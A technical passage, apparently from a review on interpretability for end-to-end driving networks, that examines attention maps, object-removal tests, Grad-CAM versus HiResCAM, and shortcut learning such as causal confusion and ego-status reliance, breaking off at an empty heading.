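| Comma.ai | 522,434 | 7 hours, highway and urban | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.44–2.56 |
| HCE (a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley) | 80,180 | 1 hour, highway | 1.27 | 1.57 | 1.18–1.25 |
| Udacity | 650,690 | 8 hours, urban | 4.12 | 4.15 | 4.15–4.19 |

Adding attention therefore barely reduced accuracy on recorded frames, and on the HCE data it improved it. The three versions differ in the strength of a training penalty that encourages attention to spread across the image. As the penalty rose, the maps became visibly wider, but the error on Comma.ai data changed by only 0.12 degrees. Networks that steer about equally well can evidently have quite different attention maps.

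Attention was less successful in a more complicated network. *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) added it to ChauffeurNet, a planner that takes a top-down drawing of the scene as input. Accuracy fell, and the maps were "vague and verbose". The paper's alternative compresses the attended features into one short vector and also feeds the road layout to the planner by a second route that bypasses attention. The maps became much sparser, and accuracy was slightly better than the original planner's. But because of the second route, a lane that is dark in such a map may still determine the planned path.

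### From a heat map to a list of blobs

To divide the map into regions, Kim and Canny enlarge the 10 × 20 grid of weights to the size of the image and blur it. They scatter 500 random points over it, more densely where attention is higher. They then cluster points that lie close together in the image and in time, and discard isolated ones. The smallest convex shape that encloses each cluster defines one blob.

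The software then sets every pixel inside one blob to zero, runs the network again and records how much worse the steering prediction becomes. It repeats this for each blob and removes those that have no effect from the map shown to the user. The paper's introduction describes the masking as setting the blob's attention weights to zero. However, the published results most likely come from masking pixels, because the method section specifies pixels and the discussion mentions masking internal features only as a possible alternative, which would be faster but perhaps too coarse to separate a car from a lane marking.

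Kim and Canny found that 62% of blobs were spurious on the Comma.ai data and 58% on the HCE data. They give no share for Udacity. The raw attention maps covered lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead, but also trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. The paper explains this as a normal part of how attention works, because the network has to let through anything that might be a sign before later layers determine whether it is one. If that is right, blacking out a bush shows that the network did not need the bush in that frame, but a sign in the same place might well have changed the steering.

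The steering did not depend on most of the hot regions in these maps, at least by this masking test.

### How firm the 62% is

The share of blobs classed as spurious depends on how small a change in the output is treated as no effect. Blacking out part of an image nearly always changes the output a little, and the paper doesn't state its cut-off. Almost every blob would probably count as causal with a cut-off of a thousandth of a degree, but few would with a cut-off of two degrees. A graph of how many blobs have effects above each cut-off would have been more informative than a single percentage.

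The test also checks whether masking a blob increases the network's error relative to the human driver's steering. Suppose the driver steered at 3 degrees and the network at 4, and masking a blob brings the network to 2. Masking changed the steering by 2 degrees, but the error is 1 degree both before and after, so the blob would be discarded.

Masking a blob is also different from masking an object. With PilotNet's filter sizes, each location in the grid is computed from a patch of 61 × 61 pixels, about three quarters of the image's height. A hot location's features may therefore come from a lane marking outside the blob's outline. Blacking out the blob would then leave the marking in place, and the test could wrongly classify the location as spurious. Setting the location's attention weight to zero wouldn't remove the marking either, because the overlapping patches of neighbouring locations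 would still include it.

Testing blobs one at a time also discards redundant ones, such as two lane markings that are each enough to steer by. Serrano and Smith saw something similar in text. In 84% to 90% of documents across four datasets, the classification stayed the same when they deleted the sentence with the most attention, and also when they instead deleted a random sentence. They suggest that several sentences often each carry enough information on their own. Masking all the discarded blobs together would have been a simple check for the driving network, because a change in steering would have shown that some of them mattered.

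Redundant blobs and misplaced outlines make the spurious share too high, but masking may make it too low, since the network may react to the black patches themselves. It is hard to say which error is larger.

The test masks only blobs taken from the attention map, so it can remove false highlights but can't find regions that the map wrongly leaves dark. NVIDIA's experiment did at least test the background, by shifting it. Kim and Canny argue that attention filters dark regions out. This is partly true, but the formula never gives a weight of exactly zero, and because the patches overlap, a dark region's neighbours also carry information about it. An engineer would have to mask a dark region too before ruling it out.

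### Removing one road user at a time

Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, removed vehicles and pedestrians instead of blobs. Their network takes about one second of video and predicts whether a human driver's response would be "Go" or "Stop", which also covers yielding and swerving around something. Detection and tracking programs outline each road user and follow it through the frames. When the network predicts "Stop", the software removes one road user from the whole clip, runs the network again and records the score for "Go". It repeats this for each road user and identifies the one whose removal gave the highest score as the cause of the stop.

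To remove a road user, the software deletes that road user's own features from those the network combines and masks the pixels inside the outline. The network's partial convolutions, a type of layer developed for filling holes in pictures, can leave out masked pixels instead of treating them as black.

Li and colleagues also trained the network to handle missing objects by removing a random road user from clips in which the driver kept going and leaving the label as "Go". They assumed that a driver who was not reacting to anyone would have done the same without that road user. This improved the results in all four kinds of scene, most of all for parked vehicles, where accuracy rose from 24.7% to 39.8%. But they never removed anyone from a "Stop" clip, because the right label would have been unclear. The hole left by a removed road user therefore always came with the label "Go", and the network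 may have learned to predict "Go" from the hole itself. Masking an equally large patch of empty road would show how much of the effect comes from the hole.

The method was tested on 630 frames from a Honda dataset in which people had marked the road user responsible for the stop. A prediction counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the marked box meets a threshold, and the percentages below are averages over ten thresholds.

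| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random road user | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Highest attention weight | 36.5 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Kim and Canny's test, adapted | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| Removing one road user at a time | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |

For the third row, Li and colleagues masked detected road users instead of blobs, because blobs often don't match any object and so would have scored extremely low on overlap. They skipped road users with very little attention. Both methods that mask something and rerun the network do better than picking the highest attention weight, by a wide margin in congestion.

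But the rows come from differently trained networks, so the gap is partly due to differences between the networks. Li, Chan and Chen (2021) made a cleaner comparison in *DROID* by applying removal and attention to the same new network. Removal scored 32.5% to attention's 25.0% for crossing vehicles, 12.9% to 9.6% for pedestrians, and 28.4% to 18.7% for parked vehicles. In congestion the two were practically equal, at 57.5% and 57.4%. The 2021 paper also notes that the earlier results came from four separate networks, one for each kind of scene, which may partly explain why they were higher.

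### Accuracy against human labels

These percentages measure agreement with human annotators, not whether the method correctly identifies what the network relies on. According to the 2021 paper, the annotators marked the closest object of whatever category had caused the stop. If the network stopped because of a van in the next lane but the annotators had marked the car ahead, a removal test that correctly identified the van would score zero.

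The same ambiguity affects later tests of the method. In *Potential Fields as Scene Affordance for Behavior Change-Based Visual Risk Object Identification*, Pao, Lu and colleagues (2024) again found that removal scored higher than attention, 41.0 to 28.7 in simulation and 50.7 to 27.1 on real driving. These are F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a method misses the right object or names a wrong one. In scenes with oncoming traffic, though, removal raised 1,951 false alarms and attention 1,861. Pao and colleagues attribute such errors to the networks' poor understanding of which manoeuvres a scene allows. If a network really does stop for cars in the opposite lane, the removal test loses F1 points for correctly identifying that fault.

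A method can also score well without examining the network. *RiskBench* (Kung, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared ten methods on simulated scenes in which the dangerous object was known in advance. The removal method reached an F1 score of 33.4 and the attention method 16.6, but a rule that flagged everything within ten metres of the car reached 53.6.

The list of candidates limits this test as well. Li and colleagues considered only vehicles and pedestrians, and left out scenes in which the driver stopped for a sign or a red light. Their software selects the road user whose removal produces the highest "Go" score, even if the network still predicts "Stop". In a queue at a red light, it would therefore select a vehicle as the cause even if the network was responding to the light. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026)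 instead removes the object mentioned in a driving model's written reasoning.

Groups of pedestrians show most clearly the limits of removing one object at a time. In one scene from the 2020 paper by Li and colleagues, several people cross together, and removing any one of them gave a high score for "Go". The score should have been low, because a driver would still have to stop for the others. Li and colleagues suspected that the mask was also weakening the network's view of the people next to the one removed. When they instead painted each person out of the image and turned off the partial convolutions, the scores fell. But a ranking based on those lower scores would place every pedestrian near the bottom, even though the group is the reason the car has to stop.

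## Whether Grad-CAM reflects the trained network and the pixels it uses

Researchers have tested attribution maps by changing the input, such as by covering or shifting part of an image, and by changing the network. If a map looks the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it can't be evidence of what the trained network relies on. The output of an edge detector is the extreme case, because it is computed without a network.

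Grad-CAM passes tests that check whether its maps change when the network changes. But because its formula averages gradients, it can still highlight parts of the image that have no effect on the output.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests for image classifiers. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. On Inception v3, a large network that recognises objects in photographs, they did this in 17 steps, from the output to the first layer. After each step, they recomputed the map for the same photograph and compared it with the trained network's map.

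The second test compared the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a new network trained on shuffled labels. The new network was trained until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing. For a steering network, the equivalent would be to pair each training frame with the steering angle from another frame.

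Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient at each pixel but discards negative values at every ReLU on the backward pass, which gives much cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies such a picture by the Grad-CAM map. An engineer might choose Guided Grad-CAM for its sharper pictures or confuse it with Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM's test results don't apply to it.

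Integrated Gradients, which multiplies a form of gradient by the input image, gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers had been randomized, the signs of the values were scrambled, but the outline of a bird was still visible. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, attributed the outline to the multiplication, which copies the structure of the image into the map.

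Grad-CAM also involves a multiplication, but by feature maps instead of pixels. Those feature maps don't change while only the layers after them are randomised, so the Grad-CAM map should still partly resemble the original in the first steps of the test. In *FedXCrop* (2026), which tested a crop-disease classifier on 40 images, the rank correlation for Grad-CAM was 0.39 after randomising the final classifier and 0.18 after randomising the whole network. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) randomised every convolutional and fully connected layer of two standard classifiers and found correlations of −0.007 and 0.020 for Grad-CAM. On one of them, the variant Grad-CAM++ had a correlation of −0.502, so its new map was partly an inversion of the old one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists the result for the Grad-CAM family as partial or dependent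 on the variant.

The measure matters too. Besides rank correlation, Adebayo and colleagues used structural similarity, and by that measure Grad-CAM on Inception v3 scored about as high as the two guided methods that failed. The formula suggests why. For each small patch of the image, it multiplies a factor that compares the mean heat in maps $A$ and $B$ by a second factor that compares how the heat varies:

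$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c},$$

where cov is the covariance between the two maps within the patch, var is the variance of each map's heat there, and $c$ is a small constant. Software enlarges a Grad-CAM map from a coarse grid, so the heat hardly varies within a small patch. The variances and the covariance are then close to zero, and the second factor is close to $c/c=1$ whether or not the maps agree.

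Other measures also overstate the similarity of smooth maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a classifier that produces its own smooth map, and the maps from before and after had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical up to scale. Yet the hottest tenths of the two maps overlapped by only 11%, about what would be expected by chance. For Grad-CAM, rank correlation is probably the better measure.

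### Why passing is not enough

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to test explanations, calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for correctness. If a perfectly faithful map were inverted, so that the regions the network uses least were the hottest, it would rank the regions in reverse order of importance. Yet when the weights changed, the inverted map would change exactly as much as the faithful one, and the rank correlation would be identical.

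Random noise also passes the randomization check. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero and large variances. The second factor in the formula is therefore close to 0, which counts as an excellent result. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, and this alone improves their score.

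The same paper compared the weight test with a test that measured reliance by blurring the hottest regions of 1,000 photographs and recording how far the class score fell. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation was clearly better than the plain gradient at finding regions that mattered, even though it had failed the weight test and the plain gradient had passed. The comparison did not include Grad-CAM.

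Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when some of a network's layers are randomised. If the early layers of a steering network filter out the sky, the sky can't affect the steering whatever weights the later layers have, so it should be dark in the map both before and after the later layers are randomised. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, the scores for its 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. The network still behaved much as before, so a map that changed beyond recognition would have been inaccurate.

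They conclude that the test can show whether a map depends on the weights, but should not be used to rank methods that pass. More recent work mostly uses it that way. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, includes it only as a complementary check. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) instead tries to repair the test, with one version that averages over several samples to reduce noise and another that avoids comparing pairs of maps.

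### How the task and the network affect the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that some failed sanity checks may be due to the images. A handwritten digit, for example, is the only thing in its image, so an untrained network may respond to it because nothing else is there. A trained network's map should also highlight the digit. The two maps then match even though the method is not at fault.

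They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer differed from what an untrained network would highlight. In one, half of the digits had their bottom half removed, and the network had to detect which ones. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps for trained and untrained networks differed visibly and the trained network's map highlighted the photograph that determined the label.

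This is good evidence against the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the weights, though it rests on inspecting example maps by eye. The evidence doesn't help someone whose images resemble the digits. Dashcam images contain many objects, but bright lines on dark asphalt may well strongly activate an untrained network too. If a lane marking stayed highlighted after randomisation, an engineer couldn't tell whether the method or the scene was the cause. Yona and Greenfeld tested only plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation, both of which passed on their tasks, and they worry that the test is too weak to separate methods.

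Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended the tests to networks that draw boxes around objects. They explained the positions of the box edges as well as the object classes. This makes their work more relevant to steering, because an edge position, like a steering angle, is a predicted quantity. They randomised the weights of three detectors and scored the resulting maps on six visual signs, such as whether the map still worked like an edge detector. Higher scores mean greater sensitivity to the weights.

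| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Versions of both methods that average over noisy copies of the image had the same scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. Their evidence is fairly thin, since they scored 15 images by eye and did not test Grad-CAM. Part of the pattern also arises because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, which makes Guided Backpropagation the same as the plain gradient on that detector.

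The verdict also depends on how much a map must change to pass. The paper states in one place that every method passed, because all the maps changed to some degree, and in another that only the maps for EfficientDet-D0 passed. A pass on Inception v3 doesn't guarantee a pass on a driving network, but the weight test needs no training, so an engineer can run it on the driving network itself.

### How averaging the gradients misplaces heat

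A map can depend entirely on the trained weights and still highlight something the network doesn't use. Suppose the last convolutional layer of a network produces one 2 × 2 feature map, with activations of 4 at the top left and bottom right, and the network's output is the top-left value.

| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Activation × its own gradient | Change in output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
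| Top left | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 1/4. Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by this average, so both corners get a heat of 1 and would appear equally red. Removing the top-left activation takes the output from 4 to 0, while removing the bottom-right one changes nothing.

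Averaging can also make gradients cancel, and this might happen in PilotNet. If the output is the top-left activation minus the bottom-right activation, their gradients of 1 and −1 average to zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank, even though removing either activation would change the output by 4.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this error and proposed a remedy. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own cell, then adds up the results over the feature maps without averaging anything:

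$$L^{\text{HiRes}}_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

In the first example this gives 4 at the top left and 0 at the bottom right, which is how much the output changes when each is removed. In the second it gives 4 and −4, unless the software then applies a ReLU, which sets the −4 to 0.

The match with removal is exact for any network whose last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. The output of such a network is

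$$y=b+\sum_k\sum_{i,j}w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij},$$

so the gradient at each cell is its weight $w^k_{ij}$, and the HiResCAM value at a position is the sum of that position's terms in the output. Grad-CAM replaces all the weights for one feature map with their average, which is no longer how the network computes $y$.

Many image classifiers instead end in the structure that CAM requires, with global average pooling and one linear layer. Pooling counts all $Z$ cells of a feature map equally, and the linear layer gives the map a single weight $w_k$, so every cell has the same gradient:

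$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{w_k}{Z}.$$

Some widely used classifiers, such as ResNets and DenseNets, end in global average pooling followed by a single linear layer. In these networks, the gradients are identical across each feature map, so averaging them introduces no error and Grad-CAM produces the same attribution map as HiResCAM. Good results for Grad-CAM on these networks are therefore not evidence that the averaging is harmless in others.

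Draelos and Carin trained versions of a ResNet and a DenseNet that ended in one fully connected layer without the pooling. On 1,449 photographs, the Grad-CAM maps deviated from the networks' actual contributions for all 20 kinds of object. Draelos and Carin also asked 42 paid workers to compare the two methods' maps for the ResNet. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlights to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object, even though the Grad-CAM maps were less accurate.

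Grad-CAM's errors can be large enough to mislead. In two chest scans, it highlighted the heart and the body wall for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

### Driving networks that keep positions apart

Global pooling suits a classifier because an object's class doesn't depend on its position, but it discards most of the information about where a lane marking is, which a steering network needs. PilotNet and the network of Khan and colleagues instead flatten their last feature maps into one long list for several fully connected layers, so each position has its own weights. Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions, so it can highlight the wrong places in these networks. When Khan and colleagues found fences and road lines highlighted in their Grad-CAM images, some of that highlighting may have come from feature-map cells that the later layers hardly used.

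Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, demonstrated the error on a classifier with the same kind of ending. The classifier's last feature maps had 14 rows, and the researchers held the weights from the lower nine rows to the first fully connected layer at zero throughout training. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of test photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

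The next test used 200 images, each showing two animals of the same kind, one in the visible part and one mostly in the blind part. The measure of misplaced heat was the square root of the sum of squared heat values in the blind part, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. Grad-CAM averaged about 22 out of 100, and HiResCAM scored 0. A map with equal heat everywhere would have scored 49, so Grad-CAM favoured the visible part, but it also highlighted animals that the network could not use.

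This is the clearest evidence that passing the randomisation tests is not enough, because we know the right answer in the blind area from how the network was built. It is usually much harder to tell whether a map is right. In the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a classifier learned to rely on a marker added to its training images. On images without the marker, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map still fell in 92% of cases on the marker's usual place, compared with 56% for a gradient map. The book interprets this as Grad-CAM exposing the shortcut. That may be right, since the absence of a marker can be informative, but a map that puts heat in the wrong place could look the same.

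HiResCAM has its own problem in the blind-area experiment, where it left the bottom 61% of every image dark although the network was blind to only 24%. It gives no heat to the nine unused rows of the feature maps, which software stretches over the lower part of the image. But the rows the network does use are computed from large, overlapping patches that reach well into that part. Pixels in more than a third of the image could therefore affect the class while staying dark in every HiResCAM map. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to cells of the feature maps, not to pixels, and PilotNet's cells also draw on large patches of the image.

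The guarantee is also lost when there is more than one fully connected layer, as Draelos and Carin acknowledge. With several layers, the effect of one activation can depend on the others. Suppose $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the activations for a left and a right lane marking, each with a value of 4, and two fully connected layers compute

$$y=4-\mathrm{ReLU}(4-A_1-A_2).$$

The ReLU receives −4 and outputs 0, so $y$ is 4. A slight change to either marking doesn't affect $y$, so both gradients are zero and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both give blank maps. Removing one marking also leaves $y$ at 4, but removing both lowers it to 0. HiResCAM still has the advantage of never highlighting a cell that the later layers ignore completely, because that cell's gradient is zero.

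An engineer can compute Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the same backward pass, so checking how much Grad-CAM's gradient averaging matters in a particular driving network takes almost no extra computation. If a parked car scores higher than the lane markings in Grad-CAM but lower in HiResCAM, the order depends on the averaging, and the engineer would have to mask the car and the markings to find out which one the steering relies on more.

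## Shortcuts in imitation-trained driving and whether a map reveals them

A network that learns to drive by imitation can pick up a shortcut, an input that predicts the expert's action in the training data without being the reason for it. The best-known example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019). Two networks learn from the same recordings of the dashboard and the view through the windscreen, but the dashboard is masked for the second network. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, while the second learns to brake for pedestrians.

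Both networks predict the recorded braking well, but only the second drives well. In the recordings, the human driver's braking switched the brake light on. On the road, the first network brakes only after the light comes on, but the light comes on only when the network brakes.

The two cars are only an illustration, and the paper doesn't report building either. De Haan and colleagues tested the problem, now usually called causal confusion, on simpler tasks and took their driving evidence from another group's experiment.

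### Adding the previous action to simple tasks

The tasks were MountainCar (getting a weak car up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, de Haan and colleagues trained one network on the ordinary input and another on an input that also included the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, the previous action was an extra number. In the Atari games, it was a small symbol drawn on the screen, which makes it closely analogous to the brake light.

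Networks with and without the extra information both had almost no error on expert recordings held back from training. In Pong, the network that saw the symbol had the lower error but scored worse when it played. Across the tasks, the networks with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never did.

Statistics on the recordings could not identify the shortcut. In MountainCar, the expert's next action shared 0.654 bits of information with the previous action, which was the shortcut, and 0.377 and 0.707 bits with the two true causes. The shortcut therefore looked more important than one of the true causes.

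De Haan and colleagues therefore looked for the causes by intervention. They described the input as a list of factors $X$ and trained a single network with random factors switched off:

$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big).$$

$G$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which factors are on, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists item by item. Each choice of $G$ is a guess about which factors matter. The software runs the network with different guesses, records the total reward, and uses linear regression to estimate how much each factor adds to the reward. Alternatively, it requests the expert's action in the situations where the network's actions differ most between guesses.

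This amounts to an ablation test scored in closed loop. On MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. For the games, another network first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 factors. In Pong and UpNDown, the method then matched a shortcut-free network that used the same compression. Asking the expert did not work for the games.

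The method also needs factors that separate the cause from the shortcut. Deliberately mixing the MountainCar inputs together lowered the reward from −137 to −145 with test episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert questions. In a car, speed is a separate numerical input that is easy to switch off, but a visual shortcut may be much harder to isolate.

The driving evidence comes from an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that also received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one without them (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove about half as far and averaged 6.49 collisions, against 3.38 for the other network. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the collision counts varied widely, and the comparison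 doesn't show what information the network used from the past positions.

### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a shortcut in a network driving in the CARLA simulator. The network received one camera image, a route command and the car's speed, which it needed because a single image doesn't show speed. But a stopped car usually stays stopped in the recordings, so the network learned a version of the speed-copying that Tampuu and colleagues describe. It stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

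A failure counted as inertia if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose as the training data grew from 2 to 100 hours, so more recordings evidently don't help if they all contain the same pattern.

As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to predict its speed from the image as well. This encourages the image features to carry information about speed, so the network depends less on the number. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the share of successful trips changed as follows:

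| Traffic | Without speed prediction | With speed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 66% | 90% |
| Regular | 54% | 56% |
| Dense | 13% | 24% |

Some cars still got stuck. The success rates also count collisions, so they measure the shortcut only indirectly.

Later work shows why the problem is hard to remove. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) treats inertia and collisions together, because a method that makes the car speed up to avoid getting stuck may also make it hit something. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drones, the network copied its last velocity command. Without that command, it used the measured velocity as a shortcut instead. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), Zhou, Shi and Li built a benchmark from Waymo's driving data to test whether planners merely extrapolate from the car's initial state.

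### How far speed alone goes on nuScenes

The same kind of shortcut can improve a planner's score on recorded drives. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examined planners on nuScenes, a widely used set of real drives. The main score is the distance between the planned path and the path the human drove, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds.

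Ego-MLP is a small network trained without camera images. Its only inputs are the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and route command. The table compares it with two well-known camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, and with a rule that continues straight at the current speed.

| Planner | Average error | Paths that hit a road user | Paths that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
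| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD without ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD with ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD with ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

Ego-MLP, which receives no images of the road, does as well on the distance measure as the best planner that uses them. One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough. But Ego-MLP's paths cross the road edge nearly twice as often as those of UniAD with ego status (last column).

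Li and colleagues also altered the inputs of the trained VAD planner, because a planner with cameras may rely on them even if one without cameras scores well. With blank camera images, VAD's object detection failed completely, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they halved the speed input and left the images alone, the error rose to 3.19 metres. A version of VAD trained without ego status depended far more on its cameras, and blank images raised its error from 1.25 to 4.33 metres.

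The blank-image result is better evidence of a shortcut than the planner's response to speed, because a planner should respond to its speed. A car at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres in three seconds, and one at 5 metres per second covers 15. But even that result depends on the measure, because blanking the images raised the share of VAD's paths that crossed the road edge by half, from 2.47% to 3.71%.

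*CausalVAD* (2026) repeated the speed tests, with inputs of zero and 100 metres per second, on a planner trained to resist such shortcuts. It reports that the planner was robust and takes this as a sign that the planner checks its speed against the visual scene. But the paper argues that a sound planner should become less certain or make errors when its inputs conflict, so it isn't clear which result would have counted against the planner.

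Ego status can also enter a network where an engineer might not look for it. The published version of VAD without ego status in its planning module still received it earlier, in the module that builds the bird's-eye-view features (an internal representation of the scene from above). Removing it there as well raised the average error from 0.72 to 1.25 metres. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the shortcut to designs that give the planning module direct access to ego status, and processes the scene and the ego status in separate branches.

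Tests of newer models that combine vision and language haven't settled how much driving networks rely on the camera image. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, found that removing the image from one such model raised its nuScenes error by only 7.1% but lowered its closed-loop safety score by 14.6%. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that vision and the car's recent motion were the main influences on the planned path, while the model's written reasoning had almost no influence.

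### What Grad-CAM would show in each case

The dashboard brake light is the easiest case for Grad-CAM because it occupies a fixed place in the image. When the light is on, the feature that detects it activates and increases the braking output, so the map should highlight that part of the dashboard, which an engineer would probably find suspicious.

The dangerous frames are those in which a pedestrian steps out while the dashboard light is off. A feature that responds only to a lit lamp then has zero activation, so the map shows no heat on the dashboard, even though the missing light is the reason the network doesn't brake. If the network has also learned a weak response to pedestrians, the pedestrian may be the brightest region. An engineer who checks only these frames could therefore conclude that the network relies on the pedestrian.

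The inertia problem is harder for Grad-CAM to reveal because the speed, like the yaw-rate history in *AutoE2E*, isn't in the camera image. Suppose a car is waiting at a light that has just turned green. The green light slightly raises the throttle output, but the low speed lowers it by much more, so the car stays where it is. A Grad-CAM map for the throttle would still highlight the green light. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that explaining a model's decisions helped its authors understand inertia, but they already knew about the problem and were looking for it.

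On nuScenes, a map of bird's-eye-view features can mix the influence of ego status with that of the road scene. If the network adds the car's speed to those features before the chosen layer, heat at a spot on the road may partly come from the speed value, and the map would not show this.

Li and colleagues found a visible trace of the shortcut when they displayed the features of two versions of their own simple planner. The strong activations were mostly ahead of the car in the version without ego status, but close around the car and often behind it in the version with ego status. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the planner no longer needed to extract much from the images. This is a useful warning sign, but it comes from a few example scenes and required a second network for comparison. The display also shows activations without gradients, so it isn't a Grad-CAM map.

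*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) points out that tests with altered images and speeds show that a network uses a shortcut but don't explain why. The network may never have detected the hazard, or it may have detected it without connecting it to the brakes. Grad-CAM's raw values could help distinguish these cases, since a feature with almost no effect on the output has a gradient close to zero, but rescaling the map discards that information.

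### How rescaling hides a weak camera

Just as rescaled heat can't be compared between frames, it can't be compared between networks. Consider two invented networks that output braking strength in m/s². Each adds a number $b$, based on how hard the car was braking a moment ago, to the activations of one camera feature map:

$$y = b + w\sum_{i} A_i.$$

Both networks receive the same street scene, with activations of 5 for a pedestrian, 2 for a parked car, 1 for a lane marking and 0 for the sky, for a sum of 8. The first network has $b = 1.984$ and $w = 0.002$, and the second has $b = 0.4$ and $w = 0.2$, so both brake at exactly 2 m/s².

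| Region | Raw heat, first network | Raw heat, second network | Rescaled heat, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.010 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Parked car | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lane marking | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two maps are identical after rescaling, but setting the camera features to zero lowers the first network's braking by 0.016 m/s² (less than 1%) and the second's by 1.6 m/s² (80%). A car driven by the first network would hardly brake for a pedestrian unless it was already braking.

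Grad-CAM is exact in this example up to the last step, so a better method for computing the heat, such as HiResCAM, would not help. If the raw values were kept, an engineer could see that the camera heat in the first network adds up to 0.016 out of a total of 2. But a ranking based on raw heat would still put the pedestrian first in both networks, because the braking number isn't among the candidates. To find out whether the camera matters at all, the engineer has to remove the camera input and the braking number, one at a time.

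### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

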